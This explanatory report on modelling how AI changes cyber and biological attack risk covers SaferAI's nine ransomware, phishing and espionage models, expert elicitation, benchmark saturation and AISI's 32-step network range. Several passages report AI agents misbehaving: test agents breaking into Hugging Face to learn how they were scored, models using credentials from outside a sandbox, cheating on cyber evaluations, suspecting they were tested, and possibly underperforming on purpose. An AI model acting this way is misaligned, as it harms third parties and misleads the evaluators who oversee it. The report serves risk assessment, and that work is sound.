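A structured search takes more work but can produce something to test. When a combination has never happened, analysts could record why rather than discard it. It might cost too much, one step might not work, or the only people able to do it might fear retaliation. Analysts could then check whether AI removes that obstacle, and check again when prices fall or a new model appears. Carlini and colleagues similarly set out, for each attack, what criminals do today and how language models could change it. Righetti also started from a catastrophe that has never happened, then asked which difficult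 steps had prevented it.

Even a complete list of combinations covers only the categories used to build it. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed an alternative that starts from an AI system's capabilities and knowledge and works forward to the harm they could cause. Murray and colleagues consider this approach systematic but warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Building a full risk model for each would be impractical, so analysts would still need a quick way to choose which ones to model.

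Some of the missing scenarios may have no human attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to work out how the test was scored. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, so the usual estimate of how many people are able and willing to attack would have been zero.

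Counting the agents as 700 actors wouldn't solve the problem, because they worked together in a single incident. An analyst could replace actors and attempts with the number of times companies run such agents and the chance that a run leads to an attack. With invented figures, 100,000 runs a year and a 1 in 50,000 chance of an attack per run give two expected attacks a year. If attacks have a 50% success rate and each success does $5 million of damage, the expected damage is $5 million a year. All of this is marginal risk, because these attacks wouldn't happen without AI.

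Tests can roughly show how often agents leave their permitted limits. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security. These rates can't go straight into the calculation. Most of the scenarios were impossible to solve without leaving the sandbox, which probably makes the rates higher than in ordinary use. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

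## How the changes combine, overlap and get counted twice

An AI system can change several parameters at once, and analysts multiply the changes. Suppose that in the extortion example the number of actors rises by 50%, each makes 20% more attempts, attempts succeed 80% more often and each success does 10% more damage. Yearly harm rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 3.6, from $100 million to $356 million, although no single change would have doubled it. Errors multiply in the same way, and analysts can easily count one improvement twice by entering it under two parameters.

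### When the choice of parameter doesn't matter

When attacks are rare, an analyst who knows that AI doubles the risk can often apply the doubling to any one parameter. Suppose 100 people could carry out a catastrophic attack, 1% of them try each year, and 1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is then 0.01 a year. Doubling the number of capable people, the share who try or the success rate raises it to 0.02. If successful attacks happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e<sup>−*λ*</sup>, which is almost equal to *λ* when *λ* is small. Here that chance rises from about 1% to about 2% whichever parameter is doubled.

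This stops being true when success is already likely, because a probability can't exceed 1. Adding attempts also starts to help less than improving each attempt. If an attacker needs only one success and has a 5% chance per attempt, adding a second attempt raises the chance to 9.75%, and doubling the success rate raises it to 10%. If the chance starts at 50%, adding a second attempt raises it to 75%, and doubling the success rate raises it to 100%.

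The choice also matters when some groups are more willing to attack than others. In the earlier example, AI doubled the number of people able to carry out the extortion scheme, but harm rose by only 20% when 2% of the newcomers tried it. Doubling the original group's success rate would have doubled the harm.

Limits on how many attempts defenders can handle can make the difference much larger. Suppose the extortionists' victims can together investigate 2,000 attempts a year. Investigated attempts succeed 5% of the time, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. If attempts double to 4,000, there are 2,000 × 5% + 2,000 × 30% = 700 successes, and harm rises from $100 million to $700 million. If attempts stay at 2,000 and their success rate doubles to 10%, harm rises only to $200 million.

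### One improvement entered twice

Suppose a test shows that an AI system doubles the success rate at the second step of the extortion attack, from 0.4 to 0.8. Harm rises to $200 million. The analyst then reasons that twice as many people now have the skill to pass that step, so she also doubles the number of actors and gets $400 million. This counts the same help twice, because the original 1,000 actors already include the people who used to fail at the second step, and the higher success rate accounts for the help AI gives them.

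The number of actors might really rise too. If the better odds attract 300 newcomers who are as successful as everyone else, there are 260 successes (1,300 × 2 × 10%) and harm is $260 million. To justify that figure, the analyst needs evidence about newcomers, which a test of the second step can't provide.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology that more people might attack as the chance of success rises, and that they don't model this link. Their experts can allow for it when estimating the number of actors, but leaving it out of the model can still lower the estimated average harm. Suppose there could be 500 or 1,500 extortionists, and their success rate could be 2.5% or 7.5%, with both values equally likely in each case. If the two are unrelated, average harm is $100 million. If the high values always occur together, harm is either $25 million or $225 million, and the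 average is $125 million.

The researchers preserve some of this connection by taking every value in a simulation run from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimate of the number of attackers isn't combined with an optimist's estimate of their success rate.

Murray and colleagues also take several precautions against double counting in their cyber models. For instance, they sometimes leave out the step of hiding from defenders, because attackers who hide well already have higher success rates at other steps. They partly account for victims' poor backups at the step where attackers spread through a network, and try not to count the backups again at the last step.

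Readers can also make this mistake when they compare published figures. In the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline ransom cost is $165,000 per successful attack. This is an average over all victims, of whom 30% pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. The estimates with AI list the ransom for victims who pay, $627,000, separately from the share who pay, 34%. Comparing $165,000 with $627,000 suggests that AI almost quadruples the cost. The comparable figure with AI is 34% of $627,000, or about $211,000, a rise of 28%.

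Separate models can also overlap. One of SaferAI's models covers criminals who steal and sell login details, and it includes the cost of ransomware attacks that buyers later carry out with those details. Suppose ransomware causes $100 million of damage a year, $40 million of it through purchased logins. An analyst who adds the damage estimated by a model of login sellers to the damage estimated by a model of all ransomware would count the $40 million twice and get a total of $140 million.

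Murray and colleagues suggest that future models could include the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to an AI system. Multiplying total harm by this probability would understate the risk, because the correction applies only to the harm that AI adds. For example, suppose a system would raise the harm from extortion from $100 million to $200 million if every extortionist had access, but safeguards keep half of them out. Harm should then be $150 million, with $100 million from the half who have access and $50 million from the half who don't. Multiplying the whole $200 million by one half would give $100 million, the same as the harm without AI.

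### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Halstead and Righetti point out that few published risk models explain how AI's hacking skills might cause harm. SaferAI published nine models in December 2025 that let us compare how the parameters change across different kinds of attack. The models use RAND's operational capacity (OC) scale, which runs from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the most important operations of the most capable states.

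| Attackers | Attack | Estimated risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs with up to $1,000 | Fraudulent emails that redirect payments | Rises, by more than in any other model |
| OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
| OC2 | Theft and sale of login details | Rises |
| OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading online services | Rises |
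| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Falls |
| OC4: leading cyber institutions | Disrupting a regional electricity company | Rises |
| OC4 | Disrupting a major electricity company | Rises |
| OC5: the most capable states | Espionage against a weapons maker | Falls |

Each model multiplies the same four parameters as the extortion example. For ransomware against small companies, the baseline is 10 criminal groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million of damage, or $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers calculated that these attacks would bring in about $210,000 in ransoms per group member before costs, which they considered plausible.

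They then estimated the parameters for two levels of AI, based on performance on the Cybench and BountyBench hacking benchmarks. One was the best AI of October 2025, and the other was a hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks used in the models. The hypothetical system generally increased the risk further. AI has improved considerably since October 2025, so the second level may now be closer to what attackers can use.

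The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated the parameters for the risk model of ransomware against small companies. For the other eight risk models, a language model simulated the experts. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, and consider the results more useful for comparisons.

They report three kinds of uplift:

- **Efficacy uplift** is the probability of end-to-end success with AI divided by the probability without it.
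- **Volume uplift** is the number of actors times attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product without it.
- **Target uplift** is the extent to which AI lets attackers move on to larger, richer or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers look for it by comparing models that differ mainly in the size of the target.

In the example at the start of this section, efficacy uplift is 1.8 and volume uplift is also 1.8, because 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. These two figures and the 10% rise in damage account for the whole increase.

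Changes in efficacy alone don't show whether total risk rose or fell. With the AI of October 2025, efficacy rose in every model except data theft and espionage, yet the total risk from data theft still rose because it had one of the two largest increases in volume. Ransomware attacks against large companies became more likely to succeed, but their total risk fell, partly because the simulated experts expected lower ransoms.

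The evidence for target uplift is mixed. The number of groups attacking small companies with ransomware clearly rose, while the number attacking large companies barely rose. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for the large target than for the small one, especially at the higher level of AI, but successful attacks increased less against the large one. Murray and colleagues also found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or unskilled attackers more.

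### Dividing the increase among the parameters

When several parameters change together, the amount of added harm attributed to each can depend on the order in which the analyst enters the changes. Suppose the number of extortionists and their success rate both really double, so harm rises from $100 million to $400 million. If the analyst enters the number of extortionists first, that change adds $100 million and the success rate then adds $200 million. If the success rate comes first, the figures are reversed.

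Murray and colleagues solve this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a parameter's contribution over every possible order. In this example, each parameter would get $150 million. The researchers apply the method to the logarithm of the risk instead of the risk itself. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, each parameter then contributes the same amount in any order:

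contribution = ln(value with AI ÷ value without AI)

They calculate percentage shares by dividing each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions. The next table shows these shares for the changes at the start of this section. The last column shows how much lower yearly harm would be if that parameter alone returned to its baseline value.

| Parameter | Multiplier | Logarithm | Share | Harm avoided if only this change is reversed |
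|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.5 | 0.405 | 32% | $119 million |
| Attempts per actor | 1.2 | 0.182 | 14% | $59 million |
| End-to-end success | 1.8 | 0.588 | 46% | $158 million |
| Harm per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 7.5% | $32 million |

Measured in logarithms, the change in the success rate accounts for 46% of the increase, but reversing that change alone would avoid 62% of the added $256 million. The figures in the last column add up to $369 million, more than the whole increase, because each change magnifies the others. The last column is therefore a better guide than the shares for choosing between countermeasures.

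The shares also don't show how large the changes are. Four parameters get 25% each whether they all rise by 1% or all double. If the number of actors doubles and the success rate halves, the shares are +50% and −50%, although the total risk hasn't changed.

No single one of the four parameters was the main driver across all nine of SaferAI's models. A parameter could account for most of the increase in risk in one model and have little effect, or even reduce the risk, in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The simulated experts' rationale was that more attempts would expose attackers to the police and require more infrastructure.

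Some of the human experts who discussed ransomware against small companies thought AI could automate the slow technical work and allow many more attempts, while others doubted that criminals would want the extra attention. The experts also disagreed about the number of actors. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the business is being accepted by a ransomware supplier, rather than anything technical. One supplier, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without a supplier, for example by reusing old ransomware code.

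### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst and network defender. The model worked through each task, proposed a range and then reconsidered it. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The researchers compared simulated and human experts on the small-company ransomware model. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. With the human estimates, the calculated increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large.

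A few moderate disagreements are enough to produce such a gap. If the simulated experts' figures for actors, attempts and damage were each 55% below the human experts' figures, their total would be about 9% of the human total (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45), even if both groups agreed on every probability. The finding that attempts per actor never rank first is also weaker because most of the models rely on simulated experts, whose estimates of quantities tended to be low.

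Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. In earlier tests, Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts could recognise harder benchmark tasks and responded sensibly when attackers became more capable or defences changed. The simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups. They also differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when the researchers described the same AI systems by their scores on different benchmarks. These tests show that the method is fairly consistent, but its estimates could still all be too low.

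The human and simulated experts both made some odd estimates. One human expert gave a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable system, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker system could.

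One explanation for the falls in risk for espionage and large-company ransomware, given in the simulated experts' reasoning, is that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The GTG-1002 campaign offers some support for this, since the attackers had to deal with results that the AI had invented. But a state that found AI unhelpful could stop using it, so this is weak support for a prediction that access to AI would reduce espionage.

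The other explanation is statistical. The researchers gave the simulated experts the baseline ranges, but the experts often replied with ranges that were much narrower and more symmetric. For quantities, the models calculate an average with this formula:

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could range from 2 to 100. The average is (2 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6, or about 24. A simulated expert thinks that AI raises the most likely number to 12 and gives a range of 6 to 20, which makes the average (6 + 48 + 20) ÷ 6, or about 12. The expert thinks AI raises the most likely number by a fifth, but the model's average falls by about half because the expert's range leaves out the small chance of a very large number.

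All four parameters fell in the espionage model, and the researchers think both explanations contributed. Simulated experts could avoid the statistical problem by estimating a multiplier for the baseline instead of a new range. If the expert in the example had answered "1.2 times as many", the average would have risen from 24 to 28.

Comparing different kinds of summary can create a similar illusion. For small-company ransomware, the baseline of $102 million a year is the product of the parameters' best estimates. The simulated experts' most likely total with the AI of October 2025 is almost the same, $103 million, but it is the peak of a lopsided distribution of simulated totals. Multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values, as was done for the baseline, gives about $260 million, two and a half times the baseline. The middle 90% of the simulated totals runs from $9 million to $1.7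 billion, so $103 million or $260 million alone gives little idea of how bad a year might be.

### Defenders who adapt

SaferAI's models hold defences constant while attackers gain access to AI. Murray and colleagues give the reason that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This assumption makes sense for a forecast of the next few months but is harder to justify over several years.

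Suppose AI raises the success rate at the second step of the extortion attack from 0.4 to 0.8, and defenders then use AI to cut the success rate at the third step from 0.5 to 0.3. End-to-end success is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%, and yearly harm is $120 million. If defenders need a year to adopt the new tools, harm is $200 million in the first year and $120 million a year after that. If they can cut the third step's success rate to 0.2 instead, yearly harm falls to $80 million, less than before anyone had AI. Leaving out defenders can therefore change both the size and the direction of AI's estimated effect on harm.

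*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents another risk model that sets the benefit of AI to defenders at zero. It calls the result gross harm and treats it as an upper bound. It attributes most of the overestimate to common attacks, for which defensive AI is already mature, and much less to break-ins by elite attackers, but acknowledges that this is a judgement and not a measurement. The result is an upper bound only if the model doesn't underestimate harm elsewhere. For example, leaving out an attack route could lower the estimate by more than leaving out defensive AI raises it.

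Average figures for defenders also hide large differences. A bank may install a new AI tool within weeks, while the poorly protected companies that Murphy and Stone worry about may take years. Attackers could then move from banks to those companies, so better defence at one target may shift some of the harm to another.

Criminals, victims and the police also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to AI. The ransomware group Cl0p used to lock victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly only steals them. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the average payment to its affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to $5,000 in 2025. A sixfold fall in one parameter could easily hide AI's effect on the others. The researchers expect to have to constantly update their models and replace some of them.

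### Estimating the parts or the whole

In an online discussion of SaferAI's models, a critic argued that it would be more accurate to show experts an AI system and ask them directly how much damage it would cause. In the critic's view, multiplying narrow estimates leaves out the most important considerations. The number of attacks may soar if they become very profitable, and if losses become severe, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. Experts can consider these effects when they estimate the total damage, but a fixed formula with four parameters can't include them.

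SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer. They also cited older studies in which breaking a quantity into parts led to better estimates. But they conceded that errors in recombining the parts might cancel out this advantage, and that the older findings might not apply to their kind of model. Their other main argument was that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it can't help anyone decide which step of an attack to defend or which test to improve.

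The critic accepted that experts could explain their totals with models of their own, but objected to the analyst choosing the model for them. Suppose two experts agree that AI will double the success rate in the extortion example and leave the other parameters alone. One expects yearly harm of $200 million, while the other expects defenders to respond and limit it to $120 million. In a survey that covers only the parameters, they will appear to agree, because the analyst's formula leaves out the defenders' response.

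The researchers answered that direct estimates can hide disagreements too. Two experts who both say $200 million may be imagining different attackers and victims. Narrow questions make it easier to ensure that everyone is estimating the same thing.

Each side is right about the weakness of the other's method, and an analyst can use the two methods to check each other. SaferAI's researchers said they would like to do this but have so far lacked the time and the money to pay experts. Halstead and Righetti used both methods for computer worms, but the two results cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show which method works better.

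Common crimes offer a better test, because actual losses eventually become known. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, the model needs to be reviewed. A direct estimate can fail the same test, but separate parameters can also show what went wrong, for instance that attempts rose as expected but fewer succeeded. That requires records of both failed and successful attacks, and criminals and victims publish very little about the failures.

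## What benchmarks and tests of AI agents can inform

Analysts can check a risk model against records of losses only after the harm has happened. To estimate the effect of a new AI system before then, they rely mainly on tests of the system.

### From a score to a parameter

SaferAI's experts estimate a parameter for about five imagined AI systems. Each system can solve a harder benchmark task than the one before, as well as all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues count a task as solved only if the AI succeeds more than nine times out of ten. They ask the experts to consider what else such an AI could do, because attackers don't need to solve the benchmark task itself. They then interpolate between the experts' estimates.

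Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and the experts give these invented values for the second step of the extortion attack:

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Success rate at the second step |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40% |
| Task 8 | 42% |
| Task 16 | 48% |
| Task 24 | 56% |
| Task 32 | 66% |
| Task 40 | 80% |

If the hardest task a new AI system can solve is task 28, halfway between 24 and 32, the success rate is 61% and yearly harm rises from $100 million to about $153 million. Analysts can repeat this calculation for every new system without consulting the experts again. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks to uplift trials largely for this reason. A trial is expensive, and its result covers only the system tested.

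Real scores rarely fit the table neatly. An AI system might solve 28 of the 40 tasks but fail at task 10 and succeed at some of the hardest. If the analyst counts the tasks solved, the success rate is 61% and the added harm is $53 million. If the analyst requires the AI to solve every easier task too, its level is task 9, the success rate is only about 43%, and the added harm is $7 million.

The number of attempts a model gets also affects its benchmark score. Meta counted a Cybench task as solved if its model succeeded once in ten tries, which is far below the reliability that SaferAI's experts are told to assume. An analyst who entered Meta's score into SaferAI's curve would therefore overstate the uplift.

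### Cybench, BountyBench and a missing benchmark

Murray and colleagues look for benchmarks that meet six criteria:

- The best AI systems still score well below the maximum.
- Other researchers use the benchmark and consider it credible.
- Its tasks resemble steps in the risk model.
- A fixed rule decides whether an answer is correct. If an AI system did the grading, replacing it could make old and new scores incomparable.
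- The tasks are realistic and substantial, unlike a long list of multiple-choice questions.
- The tasks can be put in order of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen benchmarks for their cyber models and used only Cybench and BountyBench. They generally used Cybench for parameters that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools. BountyBench contains 40 real flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and an AI system has to find, exploit or fix them. The researchers used it for parameters that depend on exploiting flaws in software that companies run.

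The difficulty of a Cybench task can be measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This measure is rough because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard. BountyBench has no equally reliable measure, so the researchers had a language model rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert checked the order of some of the tasks.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, but the researchers still used them for the steps that involve it, assuming that an AI system's technical ability gives some indication of its other abilities. That assumption is weak for fraudulent emails. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI from 2024 matched human experts at a time when the best models still failed most Cybench tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since developed a method that might eventually fill part of this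 gap by measuring how much text-based AI helps with three kinds of fraud and cybercrime.

SaferAI's models also link each parameter to only one benchmark. This keeps the experts' work manageable, because two benchmarks with five levels each would give them 25 combinations to consider instead of five. But the estimate for a step that requires both programming and persuasion will be based on only one of those skills.

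### What happens when a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Cybench is now saturated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, puts the top score at about 93% and excludes Cybench from its list of useful indicators.

The paper still describes BountyBench as unsaturated, with a best result of at most 5 tasks out of 47. In 2025, SaferAI reported a top score of 12.5% on 40 tasks, which is also five tasks, so the two results may be the same. That evidence may be out of date. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 rediscovered almost 90% of the known flaws in a company test in 2026 and would probably do much better on BountyBench than the 2025 models.

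In the example above, every AI system that solves all 40 tasks gets a success rate of 80% at the second step, no matter how capable it is. The analyst can treat 80% as a minimum for stronger systems, but can't tell how much higher their actual success rates are.

Benchmark saturation distorts some estimates more than others. If the true success rate at the second step is above 80%, the error is limited, because even certain success would be less than a quarter higher. The error in the number of attacks can be much larger, because that number has no such ceiling. For example, experts might estimate that an AI system with the top benchmark score would double the number of attacks, while a much stronger system with the same score might raise it tenfold.

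SaferAI's human experts also disagreed most about such quantities for the hardest tasks, so their estimates are least reliable at the level of ability that the best systems have now reached.

Switching to a harder benchmark requires asking the experts again and agreeing on how to run the new one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, and gives a top success rate of about 20%. But in OpenAI's test setup, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks. The two figures come from different models and different selections of tasks, so an analyst can't use both on the same curve.

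### Which parameters a score can support

A benchmark score is most useful for estimating success at a technical step that resembles the benchmark's tasks. For other parameters in a risk model, it is at best one part of the argument for an estimate.

| Parameter | What a score can help to show | What the analyst still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Success at a technical step | Whether AI can do similar work | How well real targets are defended |
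| Attempts per actor | How much of the work AI could take over | What else limits attackers, and whether they want to attack more often |
| People able to attack | Which skills attackers no longer need | Who can obtain, pay for and operate the system |
| Willingness | Almost nothing | Motives, and fear of arrest or retaliation |
| Harm per success | Whether AI can cope with larger or more complex targets | What victims lose |

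SaferAI's researchers nevertheless estimated all four of their main parameters from Cybench or BountyBench scores. To estimate the number of actors, the experts had to work out how an AI that could solve a certain puzzle would change the number of people who commit attacks. Murray and colleagues found that the experts' estimates of uplift varied much more for the number of actors, the number of attempts and damage than for probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, but the experts would also be likely to disagree if the scores contain little information about the other three parameters.

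Suppose a test shows that an AI system can do the hardest step of the extortion attack without human help. Suppose also that 100,000 amateurs could not do that step themselves. If 30% of them can get access to the system, 20% of those can set it up and direct it, and 1% of those try, there are 60 new actors. If the system is easier to use and 80% can set it up and direct it, there are 240, even though the test result is the same.

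Analysts can sometimes find evidence for these other assumptions. In 2026, AISI compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models with those of models whose developers keep the weights private. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best private models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern continues, an ability that only approved customers can use today may become available to anyone within about half a year.

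Researchers can also check the link between benchmark scores and attempted attacks against real events. One of SaferAI's models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that score and attacks don't increase, the experts probably overestimated what a high score means for criminals. An increase might still have causes other than AI, because AI systems, defences and criminal groups all change at the same time.

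### AISI's 32-step network attack

Most benchmarks test skills separately, but an attacker has to use many of them in sequence. To test whether AI agents can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that agents can attack safely. An agent has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

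AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs.

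If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would require a 96.3% chance of success at each step, because 0.963 to the 32nd power is about 0.3. A 60% chance of finishing would require 98.4%. Improving each step by about two percentage points would therefore double the chance of finishing. A test of any single step would need thousands of runs to detect such a small change reliably, which is a good reason to test the whole sequence.

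An analyst shouldn't calculate an AI agent's chance of finishing a task from the average number of steps it completes, because some steps may be much harder than others. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. If all steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, that average would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and the model should have finished about 22% of its runs. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it finished none of ten. That could be bad luck, which would happen about 9% of the time if the steps were equally hard, but it could also mean that a few hard steps stopped the model every time.

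Ten runs also give only a rough idea of how often a model can finish. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview may well be better, but a difference this large would not be surprising even if the two versions were equally good.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes that all companies strengthen their safeguards once a model can finish the range at all. It would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that a lucky run doesn't trigger the change. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still be enough. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would solve this problem, because a model would then need at least three successes in ten runs.

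A rule based on ten runs can also miss a real ability. A model that finishes 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. It might do better if allowed more tokens. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens and expects Mythos Preview would have improved further with more.

### What the range leaves out

The simulated network has no active defenders and lacks many common security tools. The test does not penalize agents for actions that would set off an alarm. Agents start with access to the network, so the result does not measure how often an attacker would get in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones is unknown.

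Even a modest risk of detection would make a large difference over 32 steps. Suppose an attacker finishes 60% of the time without defenders, and defenders have an independent 1% chance of stopping the attack at each step. The attacker then finishes 43% of the time. With a 5% chance at each step, the attacker finishes 12% of the time. If the attacker also gets into the network in only one attempt out of five, the whole attempt succeeds about 2% of the time.

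AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, partly because ranges without defences will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the best models. AISI's list of published posts, as of late October 2026, includes no results from the planned ranges.

Some successes may also come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. If an agent reaches the goal through a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do against a real target. The score can also be too low, if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Murray and colleagues warn that failing to bring out an AI system's full abilities would lower the estimates in every risk model that uses the score.

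*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also uses the range to estimate harm. It treats the 6 successes out of 10 as a 60% chance of success for one class of attacker, roughly comparable to a professional criminal group. The paper also breaks down such an attack using probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware model, which multiply to about 8%. AI may explain part of the gap, but SaferAI's figures describe attacks on companies that defend themselves, so the 60% is much too high for an ordinary company.

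The paper estimates that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public could use it online. The range has limited influence on this total because about 73% of it comes from fraudulent emails and common malicious software, which the range doesn't test. The estimates for these attacks, and most of the others, are the researchers' own assumptions. They call the calculation illustrative and acknowledge that the range doesn't directly estimate how often real crimes succeed.

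The same calculation includes a multiplier for access, set at 1 for a public online service, below 1 for restricted access and potentially above 1 for open weights. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to cut access to about 1.5% of the public level. To check whether its restrictions achieve this, a company would need data that hacking tests can't provide, such as how often banned users return or how often someone steals an approved customer's account.

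### Task length and the labour AI can save

Another kind of test measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, defined as the time a human expert would take. AISI measures this for hacking tasks, and METR does so for software work more generally. AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The time the model itself takes doesn't affect the measured length.

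Task length is therefore evidence about how much labour AI can save. Suppose an attack consists of ten tasks that each take an expert two hours, and an AI system completes each task 80% of the time. The attacker spends ten minutes checking each result and redoes the two tasks that fail. That takes 5 hours and 40 minutes of the attacker's labour instead of 20 hours, a saving of 72%. If labour is all that limits the attacker, the number of attempts could rise about 3.5-fold.

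The speed of the attack depends on how fast the AI works. If the AI does its ten tasks one after another and each takes ten minutes, it finishes in 1 hour and 40 minutes. If each takes five hours, it finishes in 50 hours, and the attack is slower than it would have been without AI. The attacker saves the same amount of labour in both cases. To estimate how much less time the victim has to notice the attack, an analyst would need to measure the AI's working time and any waiting time.

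In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. AISI also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The similarity between the two estimates is some evidence that AISI's trend doesn't depend entirely on its own choice of tasks.

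These rates can't be used directly as growth rates for attacks. If no part of an attack takes an expert longer than two hours, an AI system that can handle four-hour tasks may save little more labour than one that can handle two-hour tasks. The extra ability would matter more if it let the AI combine the parts without supervision.

AISI's tests are also close to the limit of what they can measure. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable across years. An analyst can conclude that the best models can complete many tasks that would take a specialist a working day, but can't tell from these results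 how much longer a task they could handle.

### Matching biology tests to the stages of an attack

No biology test covers a whole attack the way AISI's range covers an attack on a network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* instead divides a biological attack into six broad stages (planning, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion) and looks for a test relevant to each.

| Test | Stages | Assessment in July 2026 |
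|---|---|---|
| Long written questions used by OpenAI | Planning | Saturated |
| ProtocolQA | Planning to enhancement | Close to saturation |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Enhancement | Best AI about 52%, experts about 22% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Enhancement and formulation | New, and only OpenAI uses it |
| Predicting what biological sequences do | Enhancement | Not saturated, but only Anthropic uses it |
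| Tests of agents that use biological tools | Acquisition | Promising, but OpenAI has not published its method |

Most of these tests concern knowledge and design. The paper finds no test specifically for delivery, and only partial or unpublished ones for acquisition and formulation, where attackers face the most physical and practical obstacles. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that an AI system can answer difficult questions better than many experts, but not whether a novice could follow the answers in a laboratory, which uplift trials test.

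Like Peppin and colleagues, the paper argues that better planning may barely change the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain difficult. This is true if planning already succeeds most of the time, or if the people who need help with it would fail in the laboratory anyway. The paper also predicts that AI design tools and laboratory automation will weaken some of the physical obstacles, so the physical stages may not remain the bottleneck.

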